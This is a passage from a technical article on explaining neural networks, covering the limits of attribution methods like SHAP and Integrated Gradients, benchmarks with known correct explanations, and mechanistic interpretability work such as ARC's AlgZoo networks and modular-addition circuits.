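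Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and their theorem also covers counterfactual explanations. One solution they discuss is to give more than one explanation. The applicant in the middle could then see both options. The theorem mainly rules out reducing several options to one set of scores, so it is less damaging than it may sound.

### How to get reliable answers anyway

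All these theorems concern worst cases. An NP-complete problem can still be easy for most of the networks that people train, and Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. Similarly, a user who knows that a network is nearly linear around an applicant can learn more from a score than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues allows, but the user has to get that knowledge from something other than the scores.

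Attribution scores can also be exact but measure something other than the effect of a small change in an input. In the example with A and B, both models give the applicant an output 0.5 higher than the baseline, but this doesn't show what would happen if the applicant earned a little more.

To find that out, a user can change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for a model whose output cannot change faster than some rate L. Suppose the user wants to know whether moving one input within a range of length δ ever changes the output by at least ε. If it does so at some point, the output must differ from its original value for a distance of ε/L on each side of that point. A random test value therefore reveals the change with a probability of 2ε/(Lδ), as long as the point is not too near the edge of the range. After n random tests, the probability of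 detecting the change is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each test has a 40% chance of success, so the probability that at least one of five tests succeeds is about 92%. The test never raises a false alarm, because an input with no effect never changes the output. However, the number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. The researchers estimate that ten inputs require about 20,000 runs for a detection rate of around 90%. This is feasible for a small network, but 50 inputs would require far too many runs.

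Verifiers and logic solvers can replace such probabilities with guarantees. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) applied a logic solver to networks that classify people's risk of a heart attack as high or low. The networks had 13 inputs and between one and eight hidden layers of 50 units each. For each network, the solver had up to five minutes to explain each of 100 classifications.

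Each explanation is a logical formula, and the network gives the same classification to every possible patient who satisfies it. The formula can describe relationships between inputs, such as a condition on the sum of two measurements, whereas a sufficient reason only lists separate values.

The main obstacle is that each ReLU unit can be on or off, so each additional unit can double the number of cases to consider. An earlier version of the method never finished for networks with more than four hidden layers. The fastest approach tested on the medical data fixes nearly every unit in the state it has for the given patient, which largely restricts the explanation to that patient's linear region.

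This restriction did not make the explanations narrower. On heart-attack networks with up to four layers, the researchers compared it with a version that only encourages the solver to try the patient's own unit states first. When both versions used the same settings for generalising the formulas, every explanation from the restricted version contained the corresponding one from the less restricted version. The restricted problem is simpler, so the solver can find a general formula more easily.

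The guarantee makes explanations harder to read. Across all the benchmarks, which included image classifiers, some formulas took up tens or even hundreds of megabytes. The largest network in the main experiments had fewer than 200,000 weights, which fit in less than a megabyte, so an explanation could be much longer than the network. Kolárik and colleagues point out that software can extract simpler information from a formula within seconds, such as how far a particular input could change without affecting the classification. An existing tool called VeriX was slightly faster on the heart-attack data, and its explanations take up only a few kilobytes because they give a separate range for each input. In the plotted examples, however, these ranges covered only small rectangles around the patient's values, while the longer formulas followed the network's decision boundary much more closely.

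## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

The theorems in the previous section show that explanations can mislead, but not how often they do. Researchers can't measure this on an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows the correct explanation to compare with. They therefore build cases where they know the correct explanation in advance, or know that it has to change.

Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle which of two explanations is more faithful. Suppose a lender's model gives a risk score of 0.6 to applicants with missed payments, 0.9 to those who have both lost a job and recently moved, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant with all three problems gets the higher score, 0.9. One explanation of that score names the missed payments as the main reason, and another names the lost job.

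A *sufficiency* test keeps only the input that an explanation names. Missed payments alone give a score of 0.6 and a lost job alone gives 0, so the first explanation does better. A *comprehensiveness* test removes the named input. The score stays at 0.9 without the missed payments but falls to 0.6 without the lost job, so the second explanation does better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests and a third, which checks how well attribution scores predict the effect of random changes to the input, can all contradict one another. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that anyone who runs such a test has to justify those choices by what the explanation is for.

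*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the inputs that determine the right answer in the data from the inputs that influence the model's output. An experiment can treat either set as the correct explanation. If it uses only the first, a correct explanation of a model that learned a pattern its designer did not intend will look wrong, and the experiment can't distinguish it from an explanation that misdescribes the model.

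### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation that depends on the learned weights should change. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

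Gradients changed substantially in both tests. *Guided Backpropagation*, a variant that discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU unit, gave almost the same picture no matter how many layers were randomized. Its pictures looked convincing, but so did those of a simple edge detector, which uses no model.

The signs of Integrated Gradients scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the ranking by absolute size stayed similar and the pictures of the scores still showed the original object. The ranking and pictures changed little partly because an input equal to its baseline always scores zero. With a baseline of zero, a black pixel or a zero in a table therefore scores zero whatever the weights are.

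Later work considerably weakened the case for the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass on specially designed tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that explanations made of random noise get nearly the best possible score, because any difference between the two pictures raises the score.

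Binder and colleagues also note that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay the same when later layers are randomised. If the first layers ignore an input, no choice of weights in the later layers can make the output depend on it, so its score should be zero both before and after randomisation. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on randomisation but clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients at predicting which parts of an image affect the output when blurred. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs, one that averages out noise and another that doesn't use the similarity measure.

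The original idea holds only in a narrow form. If a method's scores stay exactly the same when every weight in the network changes, they can't be describing what the network learned. But scores that stay somewhat similar don't prove that the method fails, and passing the test is little evidence that it works, since random numbers pass too.

### Networks built by hand

A researcher who sets a network's weights by hand knows its mechanism exactly. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks for tabular data this way, each with one simple behaviour. They also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on the same data.

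One of the behaviours is cancellation. In a medical model, a normal temperature may lower the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. A unit such as ReLU(x − 10c) can model this, where x is the temperature signal and c is 1 if the patient took the drug. The output is 0 at x = 1 and c = 1, and all along the straight path there from (0, 0). Integrated Gradients therefore gives both inputs zero, and the explanation doesn't show that the drug cancelled the temperature signal. Shapley values give +0.5 to x and −0.5 to c, because they average over both orders of adding the inputs, and in one order x raises the output to 1 before c returns it to 0.

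The table shows the average squared difference between each method's scores and the reference scores, first for the hand-built networks and then for the trained ones. It covers cancellation, a logical AND, and interactions in which one input sets the weight of another.

| Method | Cancellation | Interaction | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
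| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.064 / 0.072 |

All four methods had almost no error on a plain weighted sum, so the errors arise when inputs affect one another. No method was best in every experiment. Sampled Shapley values handled cancellation well, while Integrated Gradients matched the reference exactly on the hand-built interactions.

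These errors probably have different causes. Lee and colleagues derived the reference scores by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. Shapley values use a different rule to divide a joint effect between the inputs, so some of their error on interactions probably comes from this difference in convention. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the method above it in the table, so its much larger errors probably come from the estimation, for instance from too few samples. A user who ran it with the same settings would also get these errors.

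Hand-built networks can also expose faulty software. In one test, the layer-by-layer method DeepLIFT assigned high importance to inputs that had no effect on the predicted class, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum, a popular software library, applied in the wrong place. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero.

### Networks trained on planted inputs

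Hand-built networks are unlike those used in practice, so other researchers build the correct explanation into the data and train a network normally. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables with 20 inputs, of which only the first five or six affected a row's correct class. Each of the three classes had a formula, and a row belonged to the class with the highest value after random noise was added. The formulas were weighted sums in the first task, used sines, squares and a product in the second, and were mostly products of two inputs in the third. A ReLU network with four hidden layers learned each task.

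| Method | Planted inputs found in top five, linear task | Credit to noise inputs, linear | Credit to noise inputs, nonlinear | Credit to noise inputs, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 91.5% | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| SHAP | 80.1% | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.5% | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Input × Gradient | 64.3% | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| AGOP-IxG | 89.5% | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |

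SHAP found four of the five planted inputs on average in the linear task, but in the task with products it gave half of its credit to irrelevant inputs. LIME was the best at finding the planted inputs when the formulas were linear and gave the most credit to noise when they were not, as expected of a method that fits a linear model. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the output varies most across the training data.

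Katakam also reports that the share of correct top inputs fell to about half or less on the two harder tasks. This share is hard to interpret because each class formula in those tasks contains only two to four inputs. If the reference uses the formula of a single class, as it does on the linear task, the "true" top five or six must include inputs with a score of zero. Even a perfect explanation could then score not much above half.

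A bigger problem is that the reference comes from the formulas and not from the network. The network matched the labels of all the training cases, including labels that noise had changed, and got between 84% and 92% of the test cases right. It must have memorised the changed labels, and the noise inputs would have helped it tell those cases apart. Some of the credit that explanations give to noise inputs may therefore correctly describe what the network does. Katakam scored only correctly classified cases for a related reason, but a network can use irrelevant inputs and still get the answer right. Changing the noise inputs and watching the output would show how much the network depends on them.

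Researchers can cause the second kind of failure deliberately by planting a shortcut in the data. Lee and colleagues trained image networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When shapes and backgrounds were paired at random, a convolutional network's explanations placed about 95% of the credit inside the shape. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the share fell to between 50% and 53%. It fell because the network had learned to use the background, not because the explanations had got worse, and the network's test accuracy was higher (92.5%, against 86.2%). For a vision transformer, the explanations placed only about 70% of the credit inside the shape even with random pairing. The experiment doesn't show whether the transformer used the background or the explanation methods misdescribed the network.

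Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by deriving the correct explanation from the trained network itself. Their tabular data had three inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. To get the true importance of an input, they lowered it by one step and recorded the change in the network's output. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the true importances, the gradient scored 0.980, Integrated Gradients 0.642, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

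The gradient's near-perfect score is unsurprising, since a gradient almost by definition measures the effect of a tiny step. The methods might well have ranked differently if the researchers had instead reset each input to zero. The experiment mostly confirms Bilodeau and colleagues' earlier finding, on tabular data, that methods which compare an input with a distant baseline do not describe the effects of small changes.

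All the methods did worse on number sequences. The researchers turned the outlines of computer-drawn birds into sequences of up to 1,251 numbers and obtained the reference by removing a part of the bird, such as the wings. The best method, which masks random stretches of the sequence, scored 0.522, while KernelSHAP scored 0.007. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP fails because it treats each point as a separate input, although neighbouring points are closely related.

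### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

The correct explanation is not known for real data, so researchers often test an explanation by replacing the inputs it ranks highest with a neutral value and measuring how much the model's output or accuracy drops. They judge the explanation to be better if the drop is larger.

The result depends on the neutral value. The earlier applicant has a stated income of 0.8 and a recorded income of 0.3. If the neutral value is 0, only deleting the stated income lowers the output, so only that input seems to support the flag. If the neutral value is 0.8, deleting the stated income changes nothing and deleting the recorded income lowers the output to 0, so the order of the two inputs reverses. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods is also highly sensitive to the choice of neutral value.

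Like the interventional version of SHAP, deletion can produce cases unlike any in the training data. The output may then drop because the case is unusual rather than because the deleted input was important. To address this, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which deletes the top-ranked inputs from the training and test data, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than a random ranking on this test.

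But the retrained network is a different network. Suppose the original predicts defaults from the stated income and ignores the recorded income. A new network trained without the stated income can learn to use the recorded income, which is nearly always the same, and be almost as accurate. The test would then rate the stated income as unimportant, although the original relied on it. The 2018 benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy may not drop until every redundant input has been removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information about the answer remains in the altered data. ROAR is therefore a better test of which inputs are useful for a task than of which inputs a given model uses.

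The two versions of the test can favour different methods. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), the results with retraining contrasted with those from plain deletion, and Integrated Gradients even beat KernelSHAP on Bangalore house-price data.

Katakam ran ROAR on two real tables, one for predicting high income and one for predicting credit card default. The five methods performed almost equally well. The reported areas under the accuracy curves imply that, averaged over removals of up to half the inputs, accuracy was between 78.8% and 80.1% on the income data, down from 81.5%, and between 74.9% and 76.7% on the credit data, down from 77.4%. Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important inputs. It is at least as likely that the test can't distinguish between the methods, because a retrained network loses so little accuracy whichever inputs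 are removed.

### Agreement between methods

Users may feel safer relying on explanation methods when several agree about a prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often methods agree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

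The researchers then applied six explanation methods to models trained on COMPAS, which has seven inputs about criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has 20 inputs about loan applicants. They compared the methods' top-ranked inputs, the order of those inputs, and the signs of their scores. For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

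Agreement looked better when the researchers counted only how many of the top five inputs two methods shared, partly because the table has only seven inputs. Two lists of five inputs out of seven must share at least three, and two random lists share 71% on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with model complexity. Neither their experiments nor those with planted inputs varied depth by itself, so there is little direct evidence on whether extra layers make explanations less accurate.

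The methods disagreed where their definitions differ. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages them, and Integrated Gradients agreed with Input × Gradient. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, as one would expect even for a linear model, because a slope is a different quantity from a slope multiplied by a value. Correlated inputs also cause disagreement, because the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP treat them differently. Sarpong and Commey give the example of age, length of employment and account balance in credit scoring.

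Neither agreement nor disagreement among explanation methods proves whether they are right. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), the developer can set the amount of disagreement as part of a model's training, so agreement can be the result of a design choice. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 models of wine quality that were about equally good. LIME ranked the same input as the most important for every model and every test case. The paper attributes LIME's perfect agreement score to a lack of any differences to test, although it also suggests that the models may really share this pattern.

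Agreement between methods is better evidence when the methods work differently. *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME gave similar patterns on German Credit for loan length, loan amount and the status of the applicant's current account. According to the paper, this suggests that the pattern is not an artefact of one technique, but does not prove that the model has learned something true about credit. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the three methods are not fully independent.

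### From planted cases to real models

A failure on a planted task proves that a method can go wrong even when the mechanism is simple, but a success is harder to interpret. AGOP-IxG gave the least credit to noise on all three of Katakam's planted tasks but came last of five on the real income data. Katakam attributes this to the difference between explaining single cases and ranking inputs overall, which ROAR requires. That may be right, but the differences on the real data are too small to confirm or refute the planted results.

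Planted benchmarks may also overstate how well the methods work on the cases that matter most. Katakam left out misclassified cases, but people often want an explanation because a prediction looks wrong. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that faithfulness scores tended to be lower where models agreed on a wrong prediction than where they agreed on a correct one, especially for LIME.

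Results from a hand-built network may not even hold for a network trained on the same task. On the cancellation task, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 for the hand-built networks but only 0.060 for the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer gradients are exactly zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. The functions must differ somewhere along the path from the baseline, most likely between "no drug" and "drug", where the data contain no patients and training does not determine what the network computes.

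## Attempts to read small networks from their weights

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out what each part of a network does and how the parts combine. Most of the explanation methods described so far do not recover this mechanism. Researchers have got furthest with small networks trained on tasks that a programmer could solve in a few lines of code. They already know what such a network should compute and only have to find out how it does so.

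*AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their weights. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights each. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC also put substantial effort into one with 432 weights, but still cannot fully explain it.

### A network that finds the second-largest number

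The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of n numbers, one at a time, and give the position of the second-largest. Between steps, such a network keeps a *hidden state* h, which consists of one number for each of its d units and starts at zero. When the network reads the number xₜ, it updates the state:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ).

After the last number, it calculates a score for each position in the list:

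scores = C hₙ.

The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The tables A, b and C contain all the weights, d² + d + nd in total. Because the network uses the same A and b at every step, a list of ten numbers passes through ten layers of ReLU units with identical weights.

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it, using two units:

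first unit = ReLU(x − (h₁ − h₂)), second unit = ReLU((h₁ − h₂) − x),

where x is the new number and h₁ and h₂ are the previous values of the two units. At the end, the score for the first position is h₁ − h₂ and the score for the second is h₂ − h₁. For the list (0.8, 0.3), the calculation is as follows.

| Step | Number read | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | ReLU(0.8 − 0) = 0.8 | ReLU(0 − 0.8) = 0 |
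| 2 | 0.3 | ReLU(0.3 − 0.8) = 0 | ReLU(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5 |

The scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

A short explanation covers every possible list. The two units together store one number, h₁ − h₂. The network needs both because a ReLU unit cannot output a negative number. At each step, the network replaces the stored number with the new number minus the stored one. After two steps it holds x₁ − x₀, whose sign shows which number is smaller. The same two units compared a stated income with a recorded one earlier.

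The trained network has ten weights and a similar structure, but its weights are less tidy. On random numbers from a standard normal distribution, it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC explained this error rate from the weights. It first rescaled the units, which does not change the network's function, and then found that the input space has six linear regions. In each region, the second position's score minus the first's has the form

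a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. This difference should be positive when x₀ is the larger number and negative when x₁ is.

In four of the regions, the network answers correctly if the appropriate coefficient is the larger one. For example, if x₀ is positive and greater than x₁, any a₀ greater than a₁ gives the correct answer. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, near which the two numbers are almost tied. The network can be exactly right in those regions only if a₀ equals a₁, and in the trained network the two coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048.

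This tilts the boundary between the two answers away from the line x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The network is wrong for lists in the two thin wedges between the boundary and the line. Since every direction in the plane is equally likely, the wedges contain a proportion of

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

of all lists, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

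### Two standards for a full explanation

ARC calls this calculation a *mechanistic estimate*, because it deduces the network's accuracy from the weights instead of running the network on examples. In ARC's view, explaining why a network performs well amounts to giving such an estimate. Some of these estimates are crude, such as guessing that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time, so ARC judges them by two standards.

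The more practical standard is that the estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, measuring it on N random lists gives an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For the 432-weight network, which is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 lists give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate would have to get that close in the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times. For the ten-weight network, ARC needed a few operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

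The stricter standard is *surprise accounting*, which counts how many coincidences remain once someone has the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates it with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads, or 256 *bits*. One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. This explanation adds 1 bit of surprise, because the gate could have been an AND gate, and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107.

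A better explanation is that half the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true. Checking that the gates match this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. The total includes the bits used by the explanation itself, so listing every case does not count as understanding if a shorter explanation exists.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. For the ten-weight network, the total is about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the weights and whether four of them are larger than 1 in absolute value takes 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four easier regions takes 4, and handling the nearly equal coefficients in the other two regions takes 11 each. ARC has no exact figure for the optimisation, but finds 40 bits plausible because training probably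 had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

This explanation checks the linear regions roughly one by one, which cannot work for much deeper networks. The 432-weight network applies 16 units ten times, so each list produces 160 on-or-off states. An ordinary network with 160 units and ten inputs could have about 3,000 trillion regions, according to Hanin and Rolnick's rough formula for random weights. Even at one bit per region, the explanation would be vastly longer than the weights, which take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each. Checking that many regions would also take far longer than sampling.

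### From three numbers to ten

The network for lists of three numbers has four units and 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC did not want to check every region even for a network this small, so it looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also helped ARC build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

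For lists of ten numbers, ARC instead tried to find out what individual units compute. Two of the 16 units, numbered 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the others. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ + h₄), unit 4 = ReLU(x − (h₂ + h₄)).

Together these two units keep track of the largest number so far, as the following list shows.

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
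|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds how much the latest number exceeds it, if at all. Their sum is therefore the running maximum, or zero if every number so far is negative.

Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 computes approximately ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x), which is how far the latest number falls below the running maximum. Unit 6 computes approximately ReLU(h₂ − x). It compares the latest number with a maximum that leaves out the number just before it, because h₂ does not yet include that number. Unit 1 similarly leaves out the number two places before the latest.

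These *leave-one-out maxima* are useful for the task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest value, while leaving out any other number does not change it. A network with the leave-one-out maximum for each of the ten positions would have enough information to identify the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that does this and is right 99% of the time.

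The trained network has only 16 units, so it cannot be an exact copy of this design. Most of the remaining 11 units have dense connections to others, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five units are approximations, and their errors matter more for the more complex units. ARC therefore has a good idea of what some units do but cannot derive the 95.3% figure from this.

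This is still an advance on the methods in the earlier sections. An attribution method could show that the output depends on the largest numbers in a list, but not that two units store the running maximum between them. ARC's standard is demanding because deriving an error rate requires predicting when the network fails, as well as describing its typical behaviour.

### Later work on the challenge

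ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the 432-weight network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. The method should also work on average for versions of the network with random noise added to the weights, so that a lucky guess does not count.

In one reply, Martin Keane simplified the lists by setting every number except the two largest to zero. Keane found that the network was then right 100% of the time and its internal patterns were easier to see. Removing almost any unit badly hurt its accuracy. Keane also worked out which units are on at each step for the simplified lists. This gives one linear formula for each placement of the largest and second-largest numbers, or 90 formulas for a list of ten.

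Ninety formulas are far easier to study than trillions of regions, but the simplification removes all the network's mistakes, which must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. An explanation of the simplified lists covers much of how the network gets the right answer but cannot account for its accuracy of 95.3%.

ARC has since reported other results but no solution to this challenge. When it announced a related contest in May 2026, ARC still described estimating what trained networks do as challenging "even for tiny models". It plans to begin with networks that have random weights, and then update the estimate at each step of training.

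### Estimates for random networks

A single ReLU unit illustrates how to estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The weighted sum is then normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. For a normal variable z with mean 0, the average of ReLU(z) is the standard deviation of z divided by √(2π), so the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

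The units in the next layer are harder, because the outputs of ReLU units are not normally distributed. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, carries a list of statistics from one layer to the next, starting with averages and variances and going on to measures of how several units vary together. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), this outperformed sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases it was equally accurate with less than a hundredth of the computation. ("MLP" is short for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary layered network.)

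The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. The first phase of the contest, in the summer of 2026, used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by a participant with the username jamesrahenry, surveyed the methods other participants had published. According to one entry, tracking third-order statistics with ARC's reference program brought a 46-fold gain at four layers but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32. The simplest version of the method had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling.

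The best published entries in that phase all ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. One team wrote in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) that it had spent most of its effort deriving answers from the weights, and called this "the wrong branch". In a later update, jamesrahenry describes a new mechanistic method whose squared error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method on one set of 32-layer networks. The new method's error was still about eight times that of running the network on a fixed set of evenly spread inputs. Many high-scoring participants published nothing, so better mechanistic methods may exist.

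These results are some of the most direct evidence that depth itself makes a network harder to analyse, because the contest used networks of the same width and type as ARC's four-layer tests. The results cover only random networks and one quantity, the average output. Trained networks have more structure, which could make the problem easier for a method that finds it. But the current method may leave out the statistics that matter in a trained network, so ARC expects to need extra information about which statistics to track.

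### Two ways to add on a clock

Some much larger networks have been easier to read. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with more than 200,000 weights. It had learned to add two whole numbers *modulo* 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12.

They found that the network places the numbers around a circle. A number a is at the angle wa, where w is a fixed multiple of 2π/113, and the network stores it as cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then combines the two inputs a and b with products such as

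cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The score for each possible answer c is roughly a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). Each term is largest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network uses five frequencies w, since a single cosine is almost as large for some wrong answers as for the right one. The network could no longer do the task when the researchers removed these five frequencies from its calculation, but it did slightly better when they removed the others.

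*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues, shows that networks can also learn a different method. The first method, which the researchers call the *clock*, adds angles as one might add hours. The second, the *pizza*, averages the positions of the two inputs.

On a clock face, 3 is at 90° and 4 is at 120°, measured from 12. The clock method adds the angles to get 210°, the position of 7. The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which is at 105°. The numbers 9 and 10 also add up to 7 on a clock, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 285°. All pairs that add up to 7 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line. To do this, it must treat opposite directions alike, which it can do with absolute values. Two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value.

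The pizza method has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every such line. The networks use an odd modulus, so two numbers are never exactly opposite, but they can come close. Using several frequencies solves this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

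Zhong and colleagues produced both types of network by changing how the transformer combines information from its two inputs. Networks that always weighted both inputs equally used the pizza method, while those with ordinary attention tended to use the clock method. Between these extremes, small design changes could switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks used both in parallel.

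These networks all solved the task, so counting right answers would not distinguish them. Their scores do differ, since a pizza network is less confident when its two inputs are nearly opposite, but someone would have to know about the pizza method to see why this matters. An explanation that is correct for one network could be wrong for another with the same training data and test accuracy.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to read. Researchers found a clear algorithm in a network with more than 200,000 weights but not in one with 432. The main reason is probably that the larger network repeats the same method at several frequencies, so one description covers much of it, as with the identical layers of the tent network. It also has far more capacity. The 432-weight network has to fit ten positions into 16 units, while ARC's hand-built design needed 22.

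The two explanations also meet different standards. Nanda and colleagues identified an algorithm and showed that the network depends on it, but they did not derive the network's accuracy from its weights. Despite earlier work on modular addition, ARC does not think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks by this stricter standard.

A network's mechanism can be readable but differ from the one its designer intended. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* (2023) describes a small transformer that the researcher Stephen Casper trained as a puzzle, in which others had to recover the rule behind its training labels. The solvers worked out how the network assigns labels but argued that nobody could recover the original rule from it, because the network had not learned that rule.

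### Checking the parts of larger networks

In larger networks, researchers usually look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. To check a candidate, they replace the values outside the circuit with constants, such as zeros or averages, and see whether the output stays about the same. They normally test only a sample of inputs, so the circuit may fail on others.

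*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses proofs instead of samples to check that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's output for every input in a continuous region. The method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, then uses a verifier to determine whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than that distance. A similar check can show whether the circuit still works when the values outside it are replaced with any others in a given range. In the paper's experiments on image networks, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input.

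Even when a circuit is proven to match the network, other explanations may also be correct. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | 0 |

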